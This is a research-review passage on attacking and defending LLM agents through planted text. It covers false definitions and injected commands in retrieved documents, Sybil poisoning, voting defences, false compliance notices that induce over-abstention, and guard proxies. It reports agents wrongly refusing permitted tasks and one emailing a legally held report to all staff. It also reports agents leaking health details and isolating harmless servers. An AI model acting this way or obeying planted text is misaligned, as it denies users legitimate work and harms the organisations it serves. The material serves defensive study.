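The ten errors from the state text all came from four incident tasks, and none was a violation. The same false definition, when placed in the developer's instructions, caused a wrong execution every time and a violation in 30 trials. Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 in half of these errors, so a rule of acting only on confident answers would have let many of them through.

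An attacker who can edit the developer's instructions has far more access than one who can only publish a document, and the researchers rightly treat the two cases separately. But a developer could create the same danger by copying a glossary from an outside source into the instructions.

The zero for appended documents doesn't mean that documents are harmless. In another test, the model always saw four passages. The attacker's definition came first or last, and the second passage was either the correct definition or neutral text. The table shows wrong executions in 120 trials, with both attacker positions combined.

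| | Correct definition missing | Correct definition present |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text in the attacker's place | 60 | 0 |
| False definition | 119 | 55 |

The correct definition prevented 64 errors under attack and 60 without one, so most of its benefit came from giving the model information it needed anyway. The attack added 59 errors without the correct definition and 55 with it, so having the correct document offered little specific protection against the false one.

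It is unclear why a false definition caused 55 errors here but none when it was appended as a document. One possible explanation is that the logged case used in the earlier test had two entries with the right meaning, whereas this test had one.

### From the search to the action

In both of these tests, the researchers gave the text directly to the model. They then added documents to the collection and let a keyword search choose the four passages the model would read. A document containing the false definition reached the model in all 60 trials and caused five wrong executions. All five were violations, and each left an urgent incident in the ordinary investigation queue.

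Adding a second document, full of likely search terms, did not help the false definition get retrieved. With both documents in the collection, the false definition reached the model in 57 trials and caused one violation. The second document took up one of the four places, which may have pushed the false definition out in the other three trials.

Jev's confidence was between 0.19 and 0.29 in all six of these errors, far lower than in many of the errors caused by false instructions.

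### Asking again without each source

The gate tests whether a decision depends on a single source that the operator has little reason to trust. It identifies who supplied each document from a registry that the attacker can't edit.

1. The model chooses an action from the retrieved passages.
2. The software looks up which low-trust sources supplied any of those passages.
3. For each such source, the software removes all of its documents from the whole collection, searches again and asks the model again.
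4. The software carries out the original choice only if every new answer is valid and agrees with it.

In symbols, the gate opens if

$$G = V_0 \wedge [\,|S| > 0\,] \wedge \bigwedge_{s \in S} [\,V_s \wedge (a_s = a_0)\,]$$

is true. Here $V_0$ means that the original answer $a_0$ is valid, $S$ is the set of low-trust sources among the retrieved passages, and $a_s$ is the answer without source $s$, with $V_s$ recording whether that answer is valid.

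The rule is conservative because it withholds the action if any answer differs. It uses agreement as a proxy for correctness. If one false document changed the model's answer, removing that document should change it back, and the gate would then withhold the action because the answers differ.

The researchers tested the gate on the clean collection and on the one with both of the attacker's documents.

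| Collection | Rule | Correct executions | Wrong executions | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No gate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Original gate | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean | Repaired gate | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Poisoned | No gate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned | Original gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Poisoned | Repaired gate | 49 | 0 | 11 |

The original gate stopped the one wrong execution, but it also withheld ten correct actions under attack and sixteen when there was no attack. Twelve of those sixteen were withheld because of a mistake in the rule. The condition $|S| > 0$ requires at least one low-trust source, so the gate blocked the action when every passage came from a trusted source. The repair lets the software act on a valid answer if the registry confirms that there is no low-trust source to remove. Applying the new rule to the recorded answers restored all twelve actions, with no new requests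 to the model.

The other four refusals on clean documents show a problem that the repair can't fix. A low-trust document may contain the right answer, and the model may choose differently without it. An attacker who wants to stop work could trigger refusals by planting a document that changes the answer, much as a false warning can make a cautious system stop.

A refusal isn't always safe. The gate stopped an error that would have left an urgent incident in the ordinary queue, but the incident then got no response at all. The researchers don't define this as a violation, though they acknowledge that a delay could do harm in a real system. The gate is an improvement here only if somebody promptly reviews the cases it holds back.

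### What twenty tasks can support

The gate had only one error to stop. The researchers didn't test it on the false definition alone, which had caused five violations. They compared it with a simpler rule that acts only when the probability of the chosen option is high enough. With its threshold set to match the gate's 44 correct actions on clean documents, the simpler rule also stopped the one error, and it allowed 46 correct actions under attack, compared with the gate's 49. A single error is too little evidence to say which rule is safer. Unlike the simpler rule, the gate needs an extra request for each low-trust source.

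Wu and colleagues call their findings exploratory. All 20 tasks come from two templates, and the researchers had already used them during development. Repeating a task three times measures how stable the model's answer is but doesn't add new kinds of task.

None of the three preplanned statistical comparisons was significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when researchers test several hypotheses at once. Two compared zero errors with zero errors. The third tested whether correct evidence gives extra protection against false definitions, beyond its general usefulness. The estimated extra reduction was 3.3 percentage points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 26.7 points to an increase of 20 points. The experiment can show that a harmful chain of events is possible and that the gate had a bug, but it can't provide reliable rates for other workflows.

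### Commands aimed at the same model

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, attacked the same version of Jev with injected commands. They adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Each case paired one of 30 attacker goals with one of 17 user tasks. The model read a tool result that contained the attacker's command. It could then finish the user's task, call the user's tool again or call the tool the attacker wanted.

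The commands raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 0.043, but the model chose that option in only nine cases (1.8%). Adding a command to ignore all previous instructions weakened the attack, and it never succeeded. Stock phrases similarly failed against operations agents and security assistants.

The researchers then gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities and let it try 24 rewrites per case, keeping those that raised the target's score. To rule out lucky answers, they counted a case as a success only if the model chose the attacker's option in at least three of five fresh calls. The success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5%, or 18 cases, and 14 of those had the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch.

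Most successful attacks occurred where the model was already close to choosing the attacker's option, or where the attacker had written most of the tool result. Only one attack succeeded in the 468 cases where the model clearly preferred the right action and the attacker's text was embedded in a larger result. Wu and Lim found this pattern after the experiment, so it needs testing on new cases.

A skilled attacker might exceed the 3.5%, because the search only chose among 72 fixed combinations of opening phrase, closing phrase and number of copies. Unlike the attacker model in the forged-message tests, it did not write new arguments.

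The two studies suggest that Jev is harder to command than to misinform. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, commands placed in the state text or an appended document caused no errors, while the false definition caused ten when placed in the state text. The comparison is uneven because, in Wu and Lim's cases, the user's request already specified what to do and the command contradicted it. In the code tasks, the model couldn't decide without a definition, so a false one supplied the missing information.

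### One vote for each document

The gate removes one source at a time, but the model still reads the remaining documents together. If an attacker publishes the same false definition under two names, removing one copy leaves another that can still mislead the model. If it does, all the answers agree and the gate opens. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the gate made the same decisions whether the attacker's two documents were registered under one name or two, but only one of the documents contained the false definition.

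In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents and a language model answers from them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which processes the documents separately. In the simplest version, the model answers the question once for each document, and the software counts the answers as votes. A false document can control its own vote but can't influence how the model reads the others.

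Suppose the software retrieves $k$ documents and the attacker can insert up to $k'$ of his own, which push out the lowest-ranked honest ones. Isolation guarantees that the attacker can't change the result if the winning answer leads the runner-up by more than $k'$ votes among the $k-k'$ honest documents that remain. This holds whatever he writes and however well he knows the defence.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a code means data theft or routine activity, and a search returns ten documents. Eight of them define the code as data theft. The documents ranked second and third contain honest mistakes and define it as routine activity.

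| Attacker's documents | Honest votes left (theft–routine) | Lead | Final vote (theft–routine) | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–2 | 5 | 7–3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6–2 | 4 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5–2 | 3 | 5–5 | No |
| 4 | 4–2 | 2 | 4–6 | No |

The attacker can force a tie with three poisoned documents and win with four. If all ten honest documents had been right, the vote would have withstood four poisoned ones. Honest mistakes therefore reduce the number of poisoned documents the vote can tolerate. Five poisoned documents out of ten would defeat any such vote, just as an estimator can't tolerate forged readings from half of its sensors.

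Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can instead extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one. It then gives the model only the frequent keywords and asks it to answer from those. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, so a false document can't gain influence by repeating a keyword.

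The researchers retrieved ten passages per question and calculated how many answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in one inserted passage. For Mistral 7B, a small model, this guarantee covered 71% of multiple-choice questions and 38% of short-answer questions. Without an attack, the model answered 71% of the short-answer questions correctly with the keyword-based defence and 69% when it read all the passages together, so the defence did not reduce accuracy there. In tests with real attacks, the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guarantee covered no questions.

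Reading documents separately has a large advantage when only one is false. In tests of the *MIRAGE* attack (2025), one poisoned document succeeded 63% of the time in a collection that also held five correct ones. This happens because a model that reads all the documents together doesn't necessarily give the answer that most of them support. But separate reading fails when the answer requires several documents. If one says that a customer has an agreement and another says what such customers may receive, neither alone is enough to decide what to send. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer.

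### When one attacker owns many sources

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RobustRAG by several of the same researchers, also has the model answer from each document separately, but a second model then checks which answers contradict each other. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if two sets are equally large, and the main model reads that set together. This preserves more detail than counting keywords. With no attack, biographies written by GPT-4o mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

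The preference for higher-ranked documents assumes that false documents seldom reach the top of the search results. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have spent two decades learning to resist manipulation. The earlier RobustRAG paper avoided relying on rank because attackers can influence it. Each position is reasonable for some systems, since a major search engine has strong protection against manipulation but a company's internal document search may have none.

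Neither method works if the attacker's documents form the majority. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) used a search to choose five passages from a pool that included three written to support the same false answer. At least one of the three reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, making them a majority of what the model read. Three documents can form that majority even when they are a negligible share of a large collection.

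When at least one false passage reached the top five, the system gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time without a defence and 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. Each defence also cut accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. Against either defence, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one false passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. The defences' guarantees apply only when few of the retrieved documents are false, so these results don't contradict them. The test also favoured the attacker, whose passages skipped the first stage of the search.

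Li and colleagues propose CoordGuard, a filter that treats close similarity between passages as a warning sign. It removes a group of passages that closely resemble one another and the question. This cut the attack success rate to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 19.2% because unpoisoned documents about the same fact also resemble one another. A milder version, which removes only unusually suspicious groups, kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

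Attackers can also vary the wording of their documents to hide that they come from one source. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared six near-identical false passages with six that made the same claim in different words. (In a *Sybil* attack, one attacker poses as many independent parties.) A filter for repeated wording caught every group of near-identical passages and none of the varied groups. Given the false passages alongside two genuine ones, Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer in 4.0% of cases when the false passages were near-identical and 22.8% when their wording varied.

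The copies still did harm, as the model answered correctly in only 16.4% of cases with copies and 19.2% with varied wording. It often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Rewording therefore matters to an attacker who wants a particular false answer, but one who only wants to prevent correct answers can paste the same text six times, provided no filter removes the copies.

A filter that compared meaning instead of wording caught 85.8% of the varied groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so a search that returned ten such passages would produce about 0.8 false alarms on average. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence that relies only on surface features of the text is using material the attacker controls. A measure of meaning has a similar weakness because it also depends on that text.

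Newer guarantees still depend on how many retrieved documents are false. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible subset of $n$ documents from the $K$ retrieved and look for a representative that lies close to most of them. With $\varepsilon$ false documents, their method requires that more than half the subsets be clean:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

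Ten documents form 45 subsets of two. Two false documents leave 28 clean subsets, which is enough, but a third reduces that to 21, which is too few. In one test with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, the method limited attack success to 1% with 71% accuracy.

Tan and colleagues defend their limit by arguing that poisoning a large part of a database is too expensive. But $\varepsilon$ covers only the documents the search returns, and in the test by Li and colleagues, an attacker needed just three poisoned documents to make up a majority of them.

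Better records of who wrote each document would let the software give each owner one vote, however many documents they had published. Few researchers have worked on this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks but only four mainly about protecting stored documents or tracing errors back to them. The software would also need to know who the owners are. A company can check this for its own staff and suppliers, but an attacker can register six websites under six names and get six votes.

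## False warnings that make a cautious system stop work

If a system stops whenever it reads a warning, an attacker who only wants to stop its work needs just one false warning, no matter how many genuine documents the system also reads. Jev's gate blocked some correct actions even when nobody was attacking it.

Attackers can also trigger such refusals on purpose. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that adversarial prompts or poisoned training data can make the safeguards that screen requests to language models reject legitimate ones. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tried to trigger refusals in agents that use tools, and calls the effect *warning-induced over-abstention*.

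### A false compliance notice

Xiao started from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated work environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which contains a real reason to stop. He chose the 63 pairs that involve conflicting evidence or a risk that emerges during the work. He then added a false notice to each task that should go ahead, stating that the item was under an urgent compliance hold.

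The notice went into text that an outsider might be able to write, such as the body of a document or a notes field. The official records still showed that the agent was free to act. The software discarded the added text in 12 pairs before any agent could read it, leaving 51 pairs for the test.

Each agent worked with its ordinary instructions and then with a "caution-first" prompt, which told it to look for any sign of risk before a consequential action and to stop and report if it found one. A pair of runs counted as induced over-abstention if the agent completed the task without the notice but failed it with the notice.

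| Model | Over-abstention, ordinary instructions | Over-abstention, caution first | Tasks completed without the notice, ordinary → caution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% → 96% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% → 71% |

Gemini was the hardest model to stop under ordinary instructions but the easiest under the caution-first prompt. The prompt didn't reduce the number of clean tasks Gemini completed, so a developer who tested it only on clean tasks would have seen no problem.

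The figures for gpt-5.4 understate the effect. The measure leaves out pairs in which the agent failed the clean task, and the caution-first prompt caused more of those failures. Of the tasks that gpt-5.4 completed in their clean version, the notice stopped about 31% with ordinary instructions and 58% with the caution-first prompt.

Xiao ran each task only once per condition and used a language model, gpt-5.4 itself, to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Both are reasons not to read much into the differences between models. The effect of the prompt is much clearer. With the notice present, Gemini completed 41 tasks under ordinary instructions that it failed under caution-first instructions, and the reverse never happened.

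The false notice included a statement that it came from an unauthenticated outside inbox and that nobody had checked it against compliance records. A real attacker would leave that out, so the test may underestimate the danger. In one run with the caution-first prompt, deepseek-v4-pro detected that the official record listed the file as approved and unrestricted, but still treated the notice as authoritative. On another task with the same prompt, it checked the records and went ahead with the task.

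### Alarming words and plain facts

In a second experiment, Xiao tested whether the agents were reacting to the risk or to the wording. Xiao added a litigation hold to seven document tasks, which in this test meant that the agent should not use or distribute the document. One version announced the hold in capital letters with explicit prohibitions. The other gave only facts, such as the case number, the date of a subpoena and an entry in the retention record. The agent should have stopped in both versions.

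The deepseek-v4-pro model always stopped when given the explicit warning and never stopped when given the plain facts. In one run it read the facts, then described the report as approved and emailed it to all employees. The other two models also stopped more often for the explicit warning. The rate was 95% with the warning and 48% with the facts for gpt-5.4, which had three runs per task, and 43% and 14% for Gemini.

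Seven tasks are too few to establish this as a general pattern. The result for deepseek-v4-pro is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the differences for gpt-5.4 (p = 0.125) and Gemini (p = 0.50) could easily be due to chance. When Xiao repeated the comparison on seven publishing tasks, the gap disappeared for deepseek-v4-pro and reversed for Gemini. The two versions also differed in more than tone. Only the explicit one forbade the agent to continue, so the agents may have been obeying that order.

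If the pattern holds elsewhere, attackers have an advantage, because they can write a false warning in whatever words work best, while genuine risks often appear in a company's files as only a date and a case number.

### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao proposes a protocol called *Verify-Before-Abstain*. Each record carries a label showing how far the agent should trust its source, and the agent handles a warning in these steps:

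1. If the warning comes from a verified or official source, stop.
2. If it comes only from a low-trust source, look for confirmation in the official records, through a checking tool or in the content itself.
3. If the risk is real, stop and report it, whoever raised it.
4. If nothing confirms the warning, carry on with the task. The agent may mention the warning to the user.

The agent has to examine the content because an untrusted source can be right. If a stranger writes in a note that a file contains medical records, the agent can open the file to check.

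The table shows how often the agents completed tasks that contained the false notice. There were 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Setting and model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, deepseek-v4-pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Documents, gpt-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Documents, gemini-3-flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing, deepseek-v4-pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
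| Publishing, gpt-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing, gemini-3-flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The protocol did much better than the caution-first prompt, but it replaced that prompt, so some of the improvement comes from no longer telling the agent to stop at any sign of risk. Across the six rows, the agents completed 71 of 93 tasks with the protocol and 69 with ordinary instructions. The protocol is therefore a much better way to ask for caution than the caution-first prompt, but there is little evidence that it helps an agent whose instructions don't stress caution.

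The protocol also depended on trust labels that Xiao supplied himself and that were always correct except in one deliberate test, which is help a working system would lack. The agents didn't have to work out who had written the notice, and nothing authenticated the labels. Xiao acknowledges that the experiments don't show how to authenticate provenance in practice.

Two further tests gave the attacker more power. In the first, Xiao forged the label so that the notice appeared to come from a verified system source, but left the official approval records unchanged. On the document tasks, gpt-5.4 wrongly stopped in 20% of cases, down from 27% with honest labels, while Gemini's rate rose from 0% to 7% and deepseek-v4-pro's stayed at 0%. In the logs, agents checked the approval records, which still contradicted the notice. On the publishing tasks, the forged label raised Gemini's rate from 25%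 to 38%, while the other two models' rates fell slightly.

This forgery was rather easy to resist because the notice's unchanged text still contained a statement that nobody had verified it, which contradicted the forged label. An attacker who could change the label would surely change the text as well.

In the second test, Xiao altered the official records to show that the approval had been revoked. On the document tasks, the three models then stopped in 100%, 93% and 93% of cases, which was correct given the evidence they had.

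A rule that makes an agent discount unverified warnings might also make it ignore a true one. To test this, Xiao added invented health details and identity numbers to seven documents, along with an unverified note pointing them out. On the document-analysis tasks, deepseek-v4-pro disclosed the details in none of the seven cases under ordinary instructions and in one under the protocol, while GPT-5.4 disclosed nothing under either.

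The agents did much worse on seven publishing tasks. With the protocol, Deepseek-v4-pro went from three leaks to two, gpt-5.4 from two to three and Gemini from four to one. The total was nine leaks in 21 cases with ordinary instructions and six with the protocol. There is no sign here that the protocol makes leaks more common, but an agent that discloses health records in six of 21 cases is not fit to publish documents unsupervised.

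### When the safe action does the damage

The cautious response in these tests was to do nothing, but in incident response it is often to disconnect a computer or block a website before an intrusion spreads. An attacker who plants false evidence that a healthy server has been compromised may get the defenders to shut it down.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates this work. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen passwords, moves to other machines, reaches the data and tries to copy it out. The defending agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, which include some planted text. It can isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts. The simulation scores the agent on what it does, regardless of what it claims in its final report.

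The table covers 40 episodes per model. The first two columns are counts converted from percentages. The last column shows how many of the agent's containment actions came after it fetched trusted evidence about the target.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any | Actions taken after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% |
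| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually acted against something harmless too. GPT-5.2 began containment at step four on average. It regularly blocked ordinary billing and staff websites, apparently because attackers often target such sites, not because of anything in the logs.

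Sonnet 4.5 made a wrong containment in only 45% of episodes, which is why Barnes describes it as partly calibrated. Its advantage comes mostly from acting less often, since it was wrong about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 when it did act. In the 15 episodes where it contained nothing, the attacker always reached the stage of copying data out, according to *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), a later account of the project. The scoring doesn't deduct points for missed containment, so the overall scores don't fully reflect the harm from failing to act.

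The later account covers eight models, which made wrong containments in 45% to 97.5% of episodes. Sonnet 4.6 looked up trusted evidence before 72.2% of its containment actions, more than any other model, yet it contained a wrong target in 92.5% of episodes. An agent can fetch the right record and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which is a risk for any protocol built on verification. OpenSec (2026), the project's leaderboard page, notes that all models ran with default settings, under which Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no extended reasoning. Those two models might do better with it.

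The simulation doesn't show how many of the wrong containments the planted text caused, because every scenario contained such text and there is no clean version for comparison. GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that many of the errors would have happened anyway. Barnes reports how often an agent used a name or address that appeared only in planted text. Among the four models in the table, this happened in 0% to 7% of episodes for crude commands and 15% to 25% for text that resembled ordinary security material. The later account gives 45% for Opus 4.6. These figures would also include an agent that only searched the logs for the planted name, so they are not a count of successful attacks.

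### How likely harm has to be before stopping pays

Whether a warning justifies stopping depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful. If it is safe, carrying it out brings a benefit $B$, and if it is harmful, it causes a loss $L$. Stopping brings neither. The agent should act if the expected result is positive:

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

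Suppose an agent sends documents to customers. Sending a harmless document has a value of 5 and sending a confidential one has a value of −100, so the agent should send a document only if the probability that it is confidential is below a threshold of 5/105, or about 4.8%. One document in a hundred is confidential, so with no other information the risk is 1% and the agent should send the document.

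Now suppose that 90% of confidential documents carry a warning, and so does a share $f$ of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document with a warning is confidential is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times f}$$

If $f$ is 1%, this comes to about 48%, far above the threshold, and the agent should stop. If attackers add false warnings until half of all harmless documents carry one, the figure falls to about 1.8%. The agent should then ignore the warning and send the document, although this means ignoring genuine warnings too.

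The table shows the total value of 10,000 documents under three policies. The third policy assumes a check that always gives the right answer and lowers the total by 1 for each warning.

| What the agent does about a warning | 1% of harmless documents carry one | 50% carry one |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 48,005 | 23,750 |
| Ignores it | 39,500 | 39,500 |
| Checks, then decides | 48,311 | 43,460 |

An agent that keeps stopping loses about half the value of its work. If it adapts and ignores the warnings, it loses less, but it sends 90 confidential documents that it would previously have held back. As the indistinguishability theorem describes, it can't avoid both losses while genuine and false warnings look the same. The agent can tell them apart by running a check, but the attacker can still make it run thousands of checks.

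The system switches from stopping work to ignoring warnings when about 18% of harmless documents carry one. An attacker who wants to block work would do best to stay below that level. An attacker who wants to leak a confidential document would go above it, so that the system ignores the genuine warning.

Real agents don't calculate like this, and few operators know how often false warnings occur. The caution-first prompt in effect sets the threshold close to zero, however useful the task is. That makes sense for an action that could kill someone, but not for sending a routine report.

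The formula also assumes that stopping costs nothing beyond the lost benefit, which is false during an intrusion. Let $q$ be the probability that a machine is compromised, $D$ the damage that isolating it would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of isolating it if it is healthy. Isolation pays if $qD > (1-q)C$, or

$$q > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

If an unnecessary outage does 20 units of harm and an unchecked intrusion does 80, the agent should isolate a machine only when the probability of compromise exceeds 20%. An unnecessary outage does much more harm when a hospital can't do without the server, so the agent needs stronger evidence before isolating it.

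### What theory guarantees

In learning theory, *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies when a system can abstain safely even though an adversary supplies some of its inputs. The system receives $T$ inputs one after another. Some are clean, meaning they come from a fixed probability distribution, and the adversary inserts the others. The system doesn't know which are which. It gives each input one of two labels or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong label counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was clean.

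A simple case is learning the amount above which payments need approval. If a payment of €400 didn't need it and one of €600 did, the system can decide any payment of €400 or less, or €600 or more, without ever making a mistake. It abstains on amounts in between. An adversary can insert any number of payments in that gap, but each one narrows it once the system learns the answer. Over $T$ payments, the expected number of clean ones on which the system abstains is at most about $2\log T$, or 18 in 10,000.

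Harder problems require the system to risk some mistakes. Goel and colleagues' method measures how much uncertainty would remain under each of the two possible labels. If a lot would remain under both, the system abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that if the choice is wrong, the correct label removes much of it.

How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. For approval limits, $d$ is 1. If the system knows the distribution of clean inputs, Goel and colleagues guarantee no more than about $d^2\log T$ mistakes and at most $6d$ false abstentions on average. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves on this. For 10,000 inputs and $d = 1$, its bound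 allows at most 32 mistakes and at most two false abstentions on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

Systems seldom know the clean distribution, and not knowing it can lead to more errors. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that in this case, for some sets of rules with $d = 1$, the combined number of errors must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension, assuming the adversary fixes the inputs in advance. Under the same assumption, Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off, on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ false abstentions for any chosen $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 inputs with $d = 1$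 could mean 100 errors of each kind, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 false abstentions.

These guarantees depend on there being no penalty for abstaining when the adversary supplied the input. This suits the example Blanchard and colleagues give, a processor that guesses which part of a program it will need next. If it declines to guess on a hostile input, it runs at normal speed. But a false compliance notice arrives inside a task that somebody needs done. The theory treats the altered task as the adversary's input and doesn't penalize refusing it, even though the attacker wants the system to refuse.

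Other guarantees limit the error rate among the answers a system chooses to give. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, adjust how confident a language model must be before it answers, using only feedback such as a thumbs up or down. Their method keeps the error rate close to a chosen target over time, even if an adversary selects the questions. They also try to keep abstentions low, but by their definition a model that replies "I don't know" to every question still meets the target.

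## Restricting actions outside the model

Planted text will sometimes mislead a model, however careful its instructions are. An operator can prepare for this by placing ordinary software between the model's decision and anything the decision could damage. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline for security teams in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. It responds to alerts by blocking network addresses, stopping programs or disabling accounts. They designed it on the assumption that an intruder writes some of the logs.

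### From an intent to a command

Small programs on the company's computers report events to a central manager, which groups related events into an incident. A language model reads the incident and an excerpt from the log, then proposes a response. It can only name a target and an *intent* from a closed list, and can't write commands. The intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run one of the operator's prepared scripts.

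Suppose the model proposes blocking 203.0.113.50. The software then makes three checks:

1. The intent must be on the list.
2. The target must have the right form, which for this intent means a valid internet address.
3. The manager inserts the address into a fixed command for the computer's operating system. The finished command may call only approved programs and may not contain characters that have a special meaning on the command line.

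In the LogJack benchmark, several models copied an attacker's commands out of a log and ran them. A model in this pipeline cannot pass such a command on, so the attacker can influence only which intent and target the model chooses.

### What the guard proxy catches

A guard proxy sits between the manager and the main model. It first uses a separate model call to check whether the incoming text contains orders or only describes an event. If the text contains orders, the proxy returns a refusal without passing the text to the main model. Otherwise the main model answers, and another call checks the answer for personal data and details of the internal network.

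The researchers tested the proxy on 200 log entries with planted text and 1,000 clean ones. Without the proxy, the model recognised 50 of the 200 attacks, a *recall* of 25.0%, and flagged no clean entries. The proxy caught 189 attacks (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one clean entry (0.1%).

Those rates look less impressive at scale. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past the proxy is

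$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$$

At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 clean entries, a million clean entries would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If 100 attacks were mixed in, the proxy would catch about 95 of them, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 0.6%, because the estimate is based on a single error in 1,000 entries. Grouping events into incidents does reduce the number of texts the proxy has to check.

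All 200 attacks came from jailbreak benchmarks, which collect requests meant to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The researchers wrapped these requests in log formats and disguised 50 of them, for example with look-alike letters. The test therefore doesn't show how the proxy handles cover stories that contain no orders, like those in Canale's tests.

An intruder could also use the proxy to hide an attack by adding an obvious injection to the same request. The proxy would then keep the log entry from the model, and the entry might go unread unless blocked entries go to an analyst.

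The proxy also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When the researchers used a smaller model to select which texts needed the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall dropped to 58.0%.

### Permitted actions on the wrong target

In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks, including a *reverse shell*, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. The 54 alerts in the test led to 41 proposed actions.

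| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | None |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 process kill | Wrong target, taken from another field of the alert |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong intent, since none disabled the account |

All 41 actions waited for manual approval, and none went ahead. The researchers conclude that the software stopped both kinds of error from taking effect. This conclusion holds for the process kill, because the target had the wrong form and the second check would have rejected it. But the four address blocks combined a permitted intent with valid addresses, so the software would have carried them out in automatic operation. Blocking an intruder's address does little harm in itself, but the stolen account would still have worked from any other address. The 14 reverse-shell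 alerts produced only one proposal, which was unusable, so an automatic system would have stopped none of the hostile programs.

The checks don't establish whether a target is the right one, as these invented proposals show.

| Proposal | Intent on the list? | Target well formed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run a "repair" program | No | – | Rejected |
| Kill the process "login-alert" | Yes | No | Rejected |
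| Block the intruder's address | Yes | Yes | Carried out |
| Block the payment provider's address | Yes | Yes | Carried out, and customers can't pay |

An attacker who can get the model to name the payment provider as a target needs only permitted commands. Models also choose wrong targets without being told to, as GPT-5.2 did in the OpenSec simulation. An operator could add a list of addresses and machines that the software must never act on. The pipeline also limits how many actions it takes at once and how soon it repeats an action on the same target, which would slow an attacker who tried to trigger many blocks.

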